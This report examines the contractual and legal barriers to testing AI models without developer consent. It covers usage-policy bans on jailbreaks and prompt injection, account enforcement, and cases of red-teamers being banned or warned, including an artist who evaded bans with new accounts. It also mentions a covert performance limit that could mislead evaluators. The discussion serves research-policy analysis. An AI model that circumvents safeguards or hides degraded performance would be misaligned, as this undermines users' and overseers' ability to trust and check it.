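# Legal and terms-of-service barriers to independent AI evaluation without developer consent

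## What is an uninvited evaluation, and how can a developer stop one?

An uninvited evaluation is a test of a deployed AI model by an outsider whom the developer has neither hired nor given specific permission. The outsider may be an academic, a journalist, a nonprofit or a curious user. The test may measure, for example, how often a chatbot gets medical facts wrong or how easily someone can get it to write malware. Much of this work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. A common tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. In computer security, a "red team" has authorization to imitate an attacker. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI researchers use the term whether or not the developer has agreed.

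The developer's consent matters because people can access most widely used models only through an account that the developer grants and can withdraw. Makers of ordinary goods have no comparable control over the people who test their products.

### Testing something the tester does not hold

Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes how the American nonprofit tests cars, appliances and food. Its staff and anonymous shoppers buy products at full retail price where consumers shop. The organization accepts no samples and decides for itself which products to rate. Once a washing machine is in the laboratory, the manufacturer cannot alter it or take it back.

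A closed model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine its behavior) stay with the developer. The tester sends a prompt over the internet, and the developer's computers generate an answer and send it back. The developer can record every prompt and trace it to an account. Longpre and colleagues note that search engines do not require accounts and many social media posts are public, whereas chatbots usually require an account and show each answer only to the person who asked. A researcher therefore cannot study a chatbot by collecting what other people see.

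The developer can also change the model during or after a test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that one model name in the programming interface of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the nine developers in their sample published enough for an outsider to check that the model currently in use is the one described in the published safety report. A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok.

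Much of this changes when a developer publishes its model's weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It never queried the developer's service, so Z.ai had no account to suspend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, as soon as its weights were public. CAISI had to use hosted services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and its capability tests used versions that are unavailable to the general public and have some safeguards switched off.

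Results from testing a model locally may not apply to the version the developer's customers use. CAISI warned that hosted versions of the same models might give different results, especially on safeguards. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company does not guarantee that the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 hosted endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Local testing also excludes the strongest models, because they are closed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and put it about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

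### A scale of consent

Writers on AI auditing usually sort evaluations by who carries them out. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the standard labels: first-party for the developer's own staff, second-party for contractors, and third-party for independent outsiders. Sorting evaluations by how far the developer has consented is more useful for determining who can stop a test. This gives roughly five categories: commissioned, invited, admitted through a program, tolerated, and forbidden.

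In a commissioned evaluation, the developer chooses the tester and offers payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out typical terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. However, one of the contract excerpts exempts noncommercial research from confidentiality if its findings come from a version already available to the public.

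An invited evaluator uses its own staff and methods, but the developer provides the access and can still set conditions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers have no way to check whether OpenAI removed anything, though the notice does not show that it did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only opts in to one.

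A researcher access program is a scheme by which a developer gives selected researchers credits, deeper access or exemptions from its rules. Here the researcher usually proposes the question and the developer decides whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants without connections at the company may never get a reply, though they draw this from informal discussions with colleagues and admit that the sample is skewed. Admission can also run out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African evaluation projects and found one, IrokoBench, that depended on five separate short-term sources of credits. Across the twelve, control over a test's design without control over the resources it ran on never brought more than partial independence. (They concede that their definitions build in part of this result.)

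Uninvited evaluations include those a developer tolerates and those it forbids. In a tolerated evaluation, the researcher uses an ordinary account, and the developer lets the test pass even though its rules forbid it or leave its status unclear. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues described enforcement at OpenAI as "often lax", though many researchers remained nervous about testing its models. A forbidden evaluation may look the same to the researcher, but the developer enforces its rules. Researchers often cannot tell which kind they are conducting until they receive a suspension notice, and the developer can change its mind after the work is finished.

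### Why outsiders do not ask, and why developers want them to

Asking a developer for permission gives it influence over what is tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a safeguard test of GPT-5.5 in which AISI's experts devised their own attack but tried it on malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. This is a sensible way to test a known concern, but a poor way to find problems that the developer has not thought of or would prefer to leave alone.

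Outsiders also want to publish without anyone's approval, and they distrust a system in which the company being tested picks its testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) compares this to companies grading their own homework. The pressure can be implicit. Adan and colleagues describe researchers who have reason to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values outside assessors for their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, but also notes that they need the developers' permission. That need is in tension with their independence, and uninvited evaluation is one attempt to avoid it.

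Uninvited evaluators see less of a system than invited ones. OpenAI has given selected assessors access to models with fewer safeguards and to records of the models' reasoning. Someone with an ordinary account who sees a refusal may be unable to tell, as Longpre and colleagues note, whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the prompt or the user interface cut off the reply. Uninvited testing is therefore a weak substitute for invited testing on questions such as whether a model hides its abilities, but it works much better for studying what ordinary users encounter.

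Developers have serious reasons for wanting control, mainly the risk of misuse. A researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends the same words as someone who wants the weapon, and the developer can't tell them apart from the words alone. A rival can also copy a model by using its answers to train or tune its own. Abraham and Bucknall found that five developers ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking, or scoring models on a standard set of tasks. Large tests also use computing time, and reviewing researchers' applications takes staff. Models sometimes reveal personal data, and a tester who extracts it then holds a stranger's information. Agreeing on terms beforehand eases several of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests contracts that protect evaluators from liability only while they keep to agreed methods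 and scope.

Companies are probably also reluctant partly because they fear exposing flaws in their products, which is the reason Stanford HAI gives. An outsider can rarely distinguish this fear from the legitimate concerns, because both lead to the same rules.

### The developer's three levers

The developer's rules are in two documents. The usage policy lists forbidden uses. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account, and they make the usage policy binding.

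The quickest way for a developer to stop an uninvited evaluation is account enforcement, which means warning the user or limiting, suspending or closing their account for a suspected breach of the rules. The developer doesn't need to go to court or have proof that would satisfy one. Many researchers depend on the same account for other projects, so a suspension can disrupt far more than a single study.

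A contract claim is slower. The developer sues the researcher for breaking the terms of service, and may ask the court for money or an order to stop.

A developer's third option is a claim under anti-hacking law. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes unauthorized access to a computer. Companies can sue under it, and federal prosecutors can bring charges. A developer might add a claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. How well either law applies to a person typing prompts into a chatbot is disputed.

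Even if a developer never uses any of these, researchers may decide not to carry out or publish research for fear of the consequences, which is called a chilling effect. Longpre and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2024. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that good-faith research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbor is a promise that researchers will not lose their accounts for such research, backed by review and appeal. The conditions would come from a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company's published rules on how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws.

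### An invented example

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives teenagers self-harm advice. Without telling the developer beforehand, the researcher opens an ordinary account, sends 2,000 prompts written in the voice of unhappy teenagers, grades the answers and publishes the failure rate (the share of answers that contained harmful advice). The table shows where each lever could apply, and includes a further step in case the developer objects and the researcher continues.

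| Step | Account enforcement | Contract claim | Anti-hacking claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an account | The developer can refuse it | None yet; accepting the terms creates the contract | None; the developer has just granted access |
| Sends 2,000 prompts | Filters may flag the subject; the developer can slow, suspend or close the account | Possible if the usage policy forbids seeking such content | Doubtful; easier to argue if the prompts include jailbreaks |
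| Publishes the failure rate | The developer can match quoted prompts to its records and close the account | Possible, with the publication as evidence | Publishing adds little, since it involves no new access |
| Opens a second account after a written order to stop | The developer can close that one too | A further breach is likely | Most plausible here |

The last row is included because a developer can withdraw authorization. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, breaking a public website's terms does not by itself make access criminal, but a clear cease-and-desist letter that the recipient has read and understood ends the authorization.

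The study itself is in danger much earlier. Suppose 7 percent of the answers are harmful. With all 2,000 prompts, the researcher can report that figure to within about 1.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A suspension after 600 prompts widens the margin to about 2 points, which is tolerable. But if the prompts ran in order of topic, the later topics have no data, and a researcher who regains access weeks later may be testing a different model under the same name.

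### What counts as good faith

Most proposals to protect this researcher depend on a notion of good faith, and Longpre and colleagues take their definition from the Justice Department. Since May 2022, the department has told its prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against "good-faith security research". To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. When the department announced the policy, it gave the example of someone acting in bad faith by looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners.

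The department took this wording from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights on exemptions from Section 1201. That recommendation concerned security research, and the definition only partly fits AI testing. The researcher in the example would meet most of it because the purpose is testing, the prompts harm nobody, and the results promote the safety of the chatbot's users. The obstacle is the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability". A security flaw ordinarily means a flaw that lets someone reach data or functions that should be closed to them. A chatbot that answers a plainly worded question with dangerous advice has a serious fault, but not a security flaw in that sense. The same is true of bias and toxic language. A jailbreak is a closer case because it defeats a protective measure, and a researcher could reasonably call that a vulnerability.

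Longpre and colleagues address the gap by widening the definition of good-faith research to cover attempts to draw out any behavior that a usage policy normally prohibits. The testing must be meant to find and report flaws, and it must be done in a way that avoids harm to others. The self-harm study easily meets these conditions, but the Justice Department has not adopted the broader definition in its manual.

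## What do the terms of service and usage policies forbid?

A developer's contract can forbid a test even if the researcher meets the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which guides prosecutors on whom not to charge but doesn't bind developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose new usage policies took effect in November 2026, both forbid jailbreaks without permission, and neither makes a general exception for research. OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the phrase.

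### Which documents apply

The researcher who wants to study self-harm advice must accept several documents, depending on how the prompts reach the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, cover individuals who use ChatGPT, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where separate terms apply. Customers who use the API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model, accept a business agreement instead. That agreement also took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Both groups must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026.

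Anthropic has the same arrangement. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, cover people who use its chatbot Claude through the app or website. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, cover API users. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), effective November 12, 2026, binds both groups.

The rules would therefore have changed during a study that ran from October to December 2026. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice before it changes its terms in ways that materially harm them. Other changes apply as soon as OpenAI posts them. Anthropic treats continued use of Claude as agreement to the new terms.

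### Getting around safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid circumventing their safeguards, which rules out jailbreak research without their permission. OpenAI forbids individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its usage policies apply the same ban to everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that the model reads) and allows them only with "prior authorization from Anthropic".

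Anthropic counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing the guardrails. This clause can be read to cover a plain request for dangerous advice, even though that isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. But Anthropic adds that having a prompt blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation".

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" could be broader still. The plainest reading is that nobody may test the safety of OpenAI's models without an invitation, which would rule out most of the research this report covers. But the phrase doesn't mention OpenAI, unlike the next item on the list, "circumventing our safeguards", so it might instead forbid using ChatGPT to probe someone else's website. The first reading seems more likely, because a separate item on the list already bans breaching other people's systems, and a second ban on that would add little.

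The same document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within "these boundaries". The permission appears in the section on training other models, so the boundaries are probably the limits on training. The permission clearly covers a test of arithmetic or coding. But a study of self-harm advice is both a model evaluation and a safety test, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the permission or the prohibition applies. Lawyers usually read a specific prohibition as overriding a general permission, which would put the researcher in breach.

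A version of OpenAI's rules in force in early 2025 let people bypass safeguards when doing research that followed the company's Sharing & Publication Policy. The current version has no such exemption.

### Asking for forbidden content

Usage policies also restrict certain subjects, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording differs in a way that affects testers. OpenAI forbids using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, and a researcher who measures how often a chatbot gives harmful advice is doing neither. Anthropic also forbids promoting or facilitating self-harm, but it gives "soliciting methods" as an example. A prompt that asks for a method fits that description even if the researcher only wants to count refusals.

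The researcher could keep the prompts in which a teenager describes feeling hopeless and drop those that ask for methods. That would reduce the contractual risk, but the published failure rate would probably make the chatbot look much safer than it is. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 prompts ask for methods, and these produce 100 of the 140 harmful answers behind the 7 percent failure rate. Without them, the researcher would find 40 harmful answers in 1,500, or 2.7 percent.

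OpenAI accepts users from age 13 but requires accurate registration details, so an adult who registers as a 15-year-old to study the protections for teenagers breaks the terms before sending a prompt. Anthropic's consumer service is for adults only, so the same study there would instead measure what happens when a teenager gets in despite the age limit.

### What the exceptions cover

The changes announced on October 8 in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) include a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the rule to extreme, repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The rule does not cover model testing and research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).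 Anthropic's main response to such cruelty will still be to let Claude end the conversation.

However, the exception is in the announcement, not the rule. The consumer terms define the entire agreement as the terms and whatever they expressly incorporate, which doesn't obviously include a news post. A researcher who sends Claude thousands of insults to see how its answers change would have to rely on the word "needless", with the announcement as evidence of what Anthropic meant. This is probably enough in practice, but the exception applies only to the cruelty rule.

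The policy's other research exceptions are also narrow. Its section on hacking allows security research if the user owns the system, has the owner's authorization, or works within an authorized bug bounty program or vulnerability disclosure policy. This exception applies only to that section, so it doesn't cover the ban on jailbreaking Claude, which is in another. The section on surveillance allows "authorized security research" and journalism, but only as exceptions to its own rules. Anthropic also lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but Anthropic decides whom to admit.

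The consumer terms let people "evaluate our Services" for personal, non-commercial use during trial periods or with limited versions of the product. This clause does not give them a right to test Claude's safety.

OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI gives national security work as an example and doesn't mention academic research.

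Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 banned the circumvention of safety filters but let Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. A researcher can cite these exceptions after a suspension, but has no right to run the test because Google decides whether they apply.

### Scripts, second accounts and shared access

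Sending 2,000 prompts by hand, at a minute each, takes about 33 hours. A script could do it in an afternoon, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict scripts in their consumer products. OpenAI forbids individuals to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic forbids automated access except through an API key or with its explicit permission. The image generator Midjourney had a similar ban on automated tools in its 2024 terms.

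The alternative is the API, which developers built for automated use. But teenagers use the app, which may add its own instructions, memory of earlier chats and age protections. A test through the API can miss all of these. Under the terms, the researcher therefore has to choose between a large study of the model through the API and a small study of the app.

Spreading an evaluation over several accounts is also risky. Anthropic forbids multiple accounts when their purpose is to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar inputs that otherwise violate the policy. A banned user may not return through a new account or an existing one, and nobody else may give them access. A banned researcher therefore can't simply ask a colleague to log in and finish the study.

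OpenAI's November policies now require anyone who runs a service through which third parties can "directly access OpenAI models" to get OpenAI's prior review and approval. The rule seems aimed at resellers, but its wording also covers a website where volunteers put questions to several companies' models and vote on the answers. Such a public evaluation would need OpenAI's consent even if no volunteer tried to break anything.

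### Training on the answers

Developers write competing-model clauses to stop rivals from copying their models, but the clauses can also affect how a tester grades and shares results. Suppose the researcher grades 500 answers by hand and uses them to train a small classifier that grades the other 1,500. Anthropic forbids using outputs "to train an AI model" without authorization, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude, so the classifier would break the rule. Grading all the answers by hand would avoid the problem.

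OpenAI bans training only for models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own models or services. A grading model for one university study is unlikely to count as one, though OpenAI supplies moderation tools that do a related job. OpenAI's business agreement, in a copy published by the reseller Carahsoft, separately bans using outputs to develop competing models, subject to a defined "Permitted Exception". The November policies keep that exception.

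The new policies also apply to people who never train a model. OpenAI forbids supplying labels, scores or rankings to train a substitute, and it applies the restrictions when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for that purpose. Posting the 2,000 answers so that others can check the grading is probably safe, because no model is being trained. Giving the graded answers to a laboratory that is building a safer rival chatbot would be a breach. A researcher who publishes the data has little control over whether others use it to check the grading or to train a rival model.

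Abraham and Bucknall found that bans on competing uses can also affect benchmarking. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train" any AI models. A university that publishes Claude's failure rate is not developing a competing product, but an institute that builds its own language model and wants to publish a comparison with Claude is at more risk of breaching the terms. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's early 2025 terms, by contrast, expressly allowed customers to train other models on its outputs.

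This issue became a public dispute in June 2026, with reports that Anthropic was blocking some work on open models. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a plan to covertly limit how competitors could use a new model, Claude Fable 5, to develop other AI models. After researchers criticized the plan, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible. The limits were built into the product, so the reports are only partly right about the contract. Neither the consumer nor the commercial terms single out open models, but both bar a developer from training an open model on Claude's outputs without authorization, or from using Claude to build one that competes with Anthropic. They don't forbid using Claude to test an open model.

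A hidden limit that makes a model do worse on certain tasks can also mislead evaluators, who may mistake the low scores for a lack of ability. They can at least exclude the affected answers when the limit is visible.

### Looking for what is inside

Both companies forbid reverse engineering, which usually means working out how a product is built by examining it. Counting harmful answers is not reverse engineering on any sensible reading, but other tests come closer to it. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including models, algorithms and systems, except where the law overrides the ban. That ban might cover getting a chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, or using patterns in its answers to work out whether the company has swapped the model.

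OpenAI's November policies explicitly forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a company may hide those steps from users. An uninvited tester may not use these methods to check whether the hidden steps match the model's stated explanation.

Unclear wording usually favors the customer, because courts tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. But Anthropic's commercial customers agree that neither party counts as the drafter, which makes it harder for anyone testing through the API to argue that unclear terms should be read in their favor.

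### Publishing the results

Software companies have restricted the publication of test results since the 1980s. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a clause to its license forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied it. Under such a provision, now called a DeWitt clause, customers can run any test they like, but other buyers don't see the results unless the company agrees.

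Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main terms contain a DeWitt clause. OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking. Anthropic's commercial terms give customers ownership of the outputs and treat inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so a customer who publishes them is not disclosing Anthropic's secrets. OpenAI also binds individual users to its Sharing & Publication Policy. In the 2022 version of that policy, OpenAI welcomed research publications about the API and didn't require advance notice.

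Testers who reach a model through a cloud provider may face extra conditions. For some years, Amazon's cloud terms have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose what others need to repeat the test and let Amazon benchmark the customers' own products in return. These terms resemble a DeWitt clause but are milder, and disclosing how to repeat a test is good scientific practice.

Anyone about to publish is most likely to worry about a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A serious safety finding, such as a high failure rate for self-harm advice, would harm the company's reputation. Anthropic may have meant the clause for quite different behavior, and using it against a careful study would look bad, but the clause has no exception for true findings. The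 commercial terms have no equivalent, which is one more reason to prefer the API.

### Closing the account

The unclear clauses matter because the developer interprets them first and can close accounts. Anthropic can limit or close an account if it only suspects a violation. On the consumer service, it can act without notice if it believes the user has broken the terms, and it may end a paid subscription for any other reason with a partial refund. Anthropic may then delete the account's data, so a researcher who keeps transcripts only in the app could lose the evidence as well as access.

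API customers get somewhat better treatment than individual users. Anthropic can suspend them only if it reasonably believes that one of several listed grounds exists, and it promises reasonable efforts to give written notice. It can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice even if the customer hasn't breached it. OpenAI may suspend or close an individual's account if it determines that the person broke the rules, or that their use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI or anyone else. OpenAI offers an appeal, and Anthropic's consumer terms also refer to an appeals process. Neither set of terms sets a deadline for a decision or makes research a defense.

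A history of lax enforcement gives little protection, because both companies state that failing to enforce a term doesn't waive their right to enforce it later.

The contracts also support legal claims against users, in addition to action against their accounts. Anthropic's consumer users agree that a breach of the use restrictions would cause irreparable harm, and they waive any opposition to a court order stopping it. They also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees arising from a breach. OpenAI asks for a narrower promise, which covers only third parties' claims and applies only to businesses and organizations. A court may or may not enforce these promises against a researcher.

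The table applies the current terms to the self-harm study.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around safeguards | Banned; exceptions for approved partners | Banned without prior authorization | Stops jailbreak prompts |
| Safety testing as such | "Unsolicited" testing banned, undefined | No separate ban | Probably stops it at OpenAI |
| Asking for listed content | Bans promoting or facilitating self-harm | Also bans soliciting methods | Uncertain at OpenAI; stops some prompts at Anthropic |
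| Automated querying | Banned in ChatGPT; API available | Banned in the app; API available | Stops a scripted test of the consumer product |
| Training on outputs | Banned for substitute models | Banned for any model without authorization | Stops a trained grader at Anthropic |
| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Little or none |
| Publishing results | Benchmarking permitted; separate publication policy | No ban; reputational-harm clause for consumers | Uncertain for consumer accounts |
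| Closing the account | For breach or possible harm; appeal | On suspicion of breach; some closures need no breach | Makes every other uncertainty riskier |
| General research exception | None | None | Researcher must ask first |

The study would carry the least contractual risk if the researchers used Anthropic's API, avoided jailbreaks and requests for methods, and graded the answers by hand. They could still test whether Claude volunteers harmful advice to a teenager who sounds unhappy, but not what it does when the teenager asks for that advice directly, which is probably what a worried parent would most want to know.

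## What has happened to people who tested without permission?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts let them close an account on little more than suspicion, but few people have said publicly that a developer closed their account for testing its model. In the public cases, developers banned testers, warned them or accused them of misconduct. None of the developers discussed here sued a tester.

Suspensions are more common than the public cases suggest. Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that they knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most accounts. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the researchers did, which rules the developers applied or whether the accounts were restored.

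### Midjourney and the film images

Reid Southen is a visual artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. In December 2023 he tried an early version of Midjourney's new image generator and found that short prompts about well-known films produced images almost identical to shots from them. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney also drew recognizable characters, such as Darth Vader, when the prompt named neither the film nor the character. They found hundreds of examples in two weeks and worried that customers might infringe a studio's copyright without knowing it.

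Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted his history the same day, as Marcus wrote in his newsletter. Southen complained, according to the technology site The Decoder, that the company had also removed him from its group on Discord, the chat service which most customers then used to access the generator. He opened a second account, reported more results and lost that one too. He then opened two more to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both. He got no refund for the first account or the last two.

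Longpre and colleagues say that such losses quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) objects that they cite nothing for the figure and don't compare it with a normal research budget. The figure is still plausible, since Midjourney's monthly plans cost $10 to $120 at the time, and one month on each of four accounts would have cost $40 to $480. That is a real expense for an artist working alone, though trivial for a university laboratory. Southen is one of Longpre's co-authors, so their paper doesn't independently confirm his account.

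Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms that forbade using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". The penalties included legal action and a permanent ban. The word "try" is a problem for testers, who can only find out whether a model copies films by trying to make it do so. In another clause, Midjourney warned customers who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The new clause didn't name Southen, and the Copyright Office called Midjourney's threat of legal action "vague and untargeted".

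Marcus and Southen believe that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing supports this, and Longpre and colleagues say the company gave no warnings or justification. But Southen was also producing images that Midjourney had good commercial reasons to block. The later bans are weaker evidence of retaliation than the first, because by then he was getting around a ban, which almost any online service forbids.

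The two also ran similar experiments on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, through Microsoft's Bing, and got similar results. They published those too and describe no ban. This is only one pair of testers, but their experience suggests the outcome depended more on the company than on the research.

Southen completed the project, and the bans probably brought it more attention. A researcher who obeyed the first ban would have had to stop after the first results.

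### Tests cut short at Baidu

Gelei Deng and colleagues tested how well several chatbots resisted jailbreaks and presented the results in *Masterkey*, a paper at a security conference in February 2024. They left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because it works best in Chinese and they were testing in English. They also found that Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks, which they said made extensive trials "infeasible". The U.S. Copyright Office quotes this passage. They ran a smaller test of Ernie in more than one language, but limited it because of the risk of suspension and Baidu's caps on how fast users could send prompts. They reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

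This is better evidence than most because the researchers say what they cut and why. It also suggests that account closures make cautious models harder to study. Suppose a company closes an account after 20 refused prompts. If its model refuses 95 percent of a tester's prompts, each account lasts for about 21 prompts, and a study with 2,000 prompts needs about 95 accounts. If the model refuses half, each account lasts for about 40 prompts, and the study needs 50 accounts. Outsiders therefore end up with less evidence that the more cautious model is cautious.

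The Copyright Office accepted the Ernie case as some evidence that account controls and rate limits hamper research. But Deng and colleagues didn't say that they would have evaded the controls if the law had allowed it. As far as anyone can tell, Baidu's enforcement stopped them.

### OpenAI's claim that the New York Times hacked ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training chatbots on its articles without permission. Its complaint included examples of chatbots reproducing articles almost word for word. On February 26, 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" to get those examples. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI didn't name the person or accuse the Times of breaking any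 anti-hacking law.

Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) describes a March 11 court filing in which the Times objected that OpenAI was treating the detection of wrongdoing as the wrongdoing itself.

OpenAI made a reasonable point about method when it said that the Times needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce "highly anomalous results", and that ordinary users can't call up Times articles at will. If that is right, the examples prove that ChatGPT can reproduce articles but are weak evidence of how often it does. Marcus and Southen concede much the same about such examples, which they call existence proofs. But making many attempts isn't hacking, because anyone measuring a rare failure would need to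 do it. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 prompts, a tester who sends 2,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing it.

Longpre and colleagues give somewhat too much weight to OpenAI's filing when they cite it as a sign that legal risk to researchers is real. The Times was gathering evidence for its own lawsuit and had lawyers to defend it, and OpenAI did not base any legal claim on the word "hack". A graduate student who read the headlines might still have concluded that sending a chatbot many unusual prompts was legally dangerous.

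### Warnings about hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI emailed some people who tried to see more, warning that they might lose access to the model if they committed further violations, Landymore reported for the news site Futurism. Ars Technica, which first reported the story, identified one recipient as Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programs (which pay people for finding flaws) for generative AI. Figueroa complained that the warning hindered his safety research.

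OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage. It had also said it wanted to monitor the unedited text for signs that the model was manipulating users, which required letting the model express its thoughts unaltered. That is a sensible reason not to show the text to every customer, but outside safety researchers wanted to see it for much the same purpose, and OpenAI made no exception for them in its warnings.

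OpenAI's warnings threatened users with losing access only if they committed further violations, but they show that enforcement can reach researchers who haven't published anything. Southen lost his account after posting his results, whereas OpenAI warned people about their prompts.

According to OpenAI's help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company's systems may detect "prompts or outputs" that conflict with its rules, such as harmful or unsafe content. The researcher in the invented self-harm study from the start of this report could therefore receive a warning even if every prompt were harmless, because the harmful answers the study is looking for could trigger one.

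### Account disputes with other causes

Some later disputes were not retaliation against testers, though they look like it. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic objected that OpenAI had used Claude in ways its terms forbade, shortly before the release of GPT-5. It said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. Anthropic was thus willing to separate evaluation from commercial use, at least for another large developer, but an unknown researcher has much less chance of negotiating such an exception.

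On November 28, 2026, a software developer posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. The post spread widely, and other developers began to ask whether it was safe to use Google's Gemini models on their main accounts. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that its systems for catching hijacked accounts had misfired and that the user's AI activity was not the cause (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the same explanation, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

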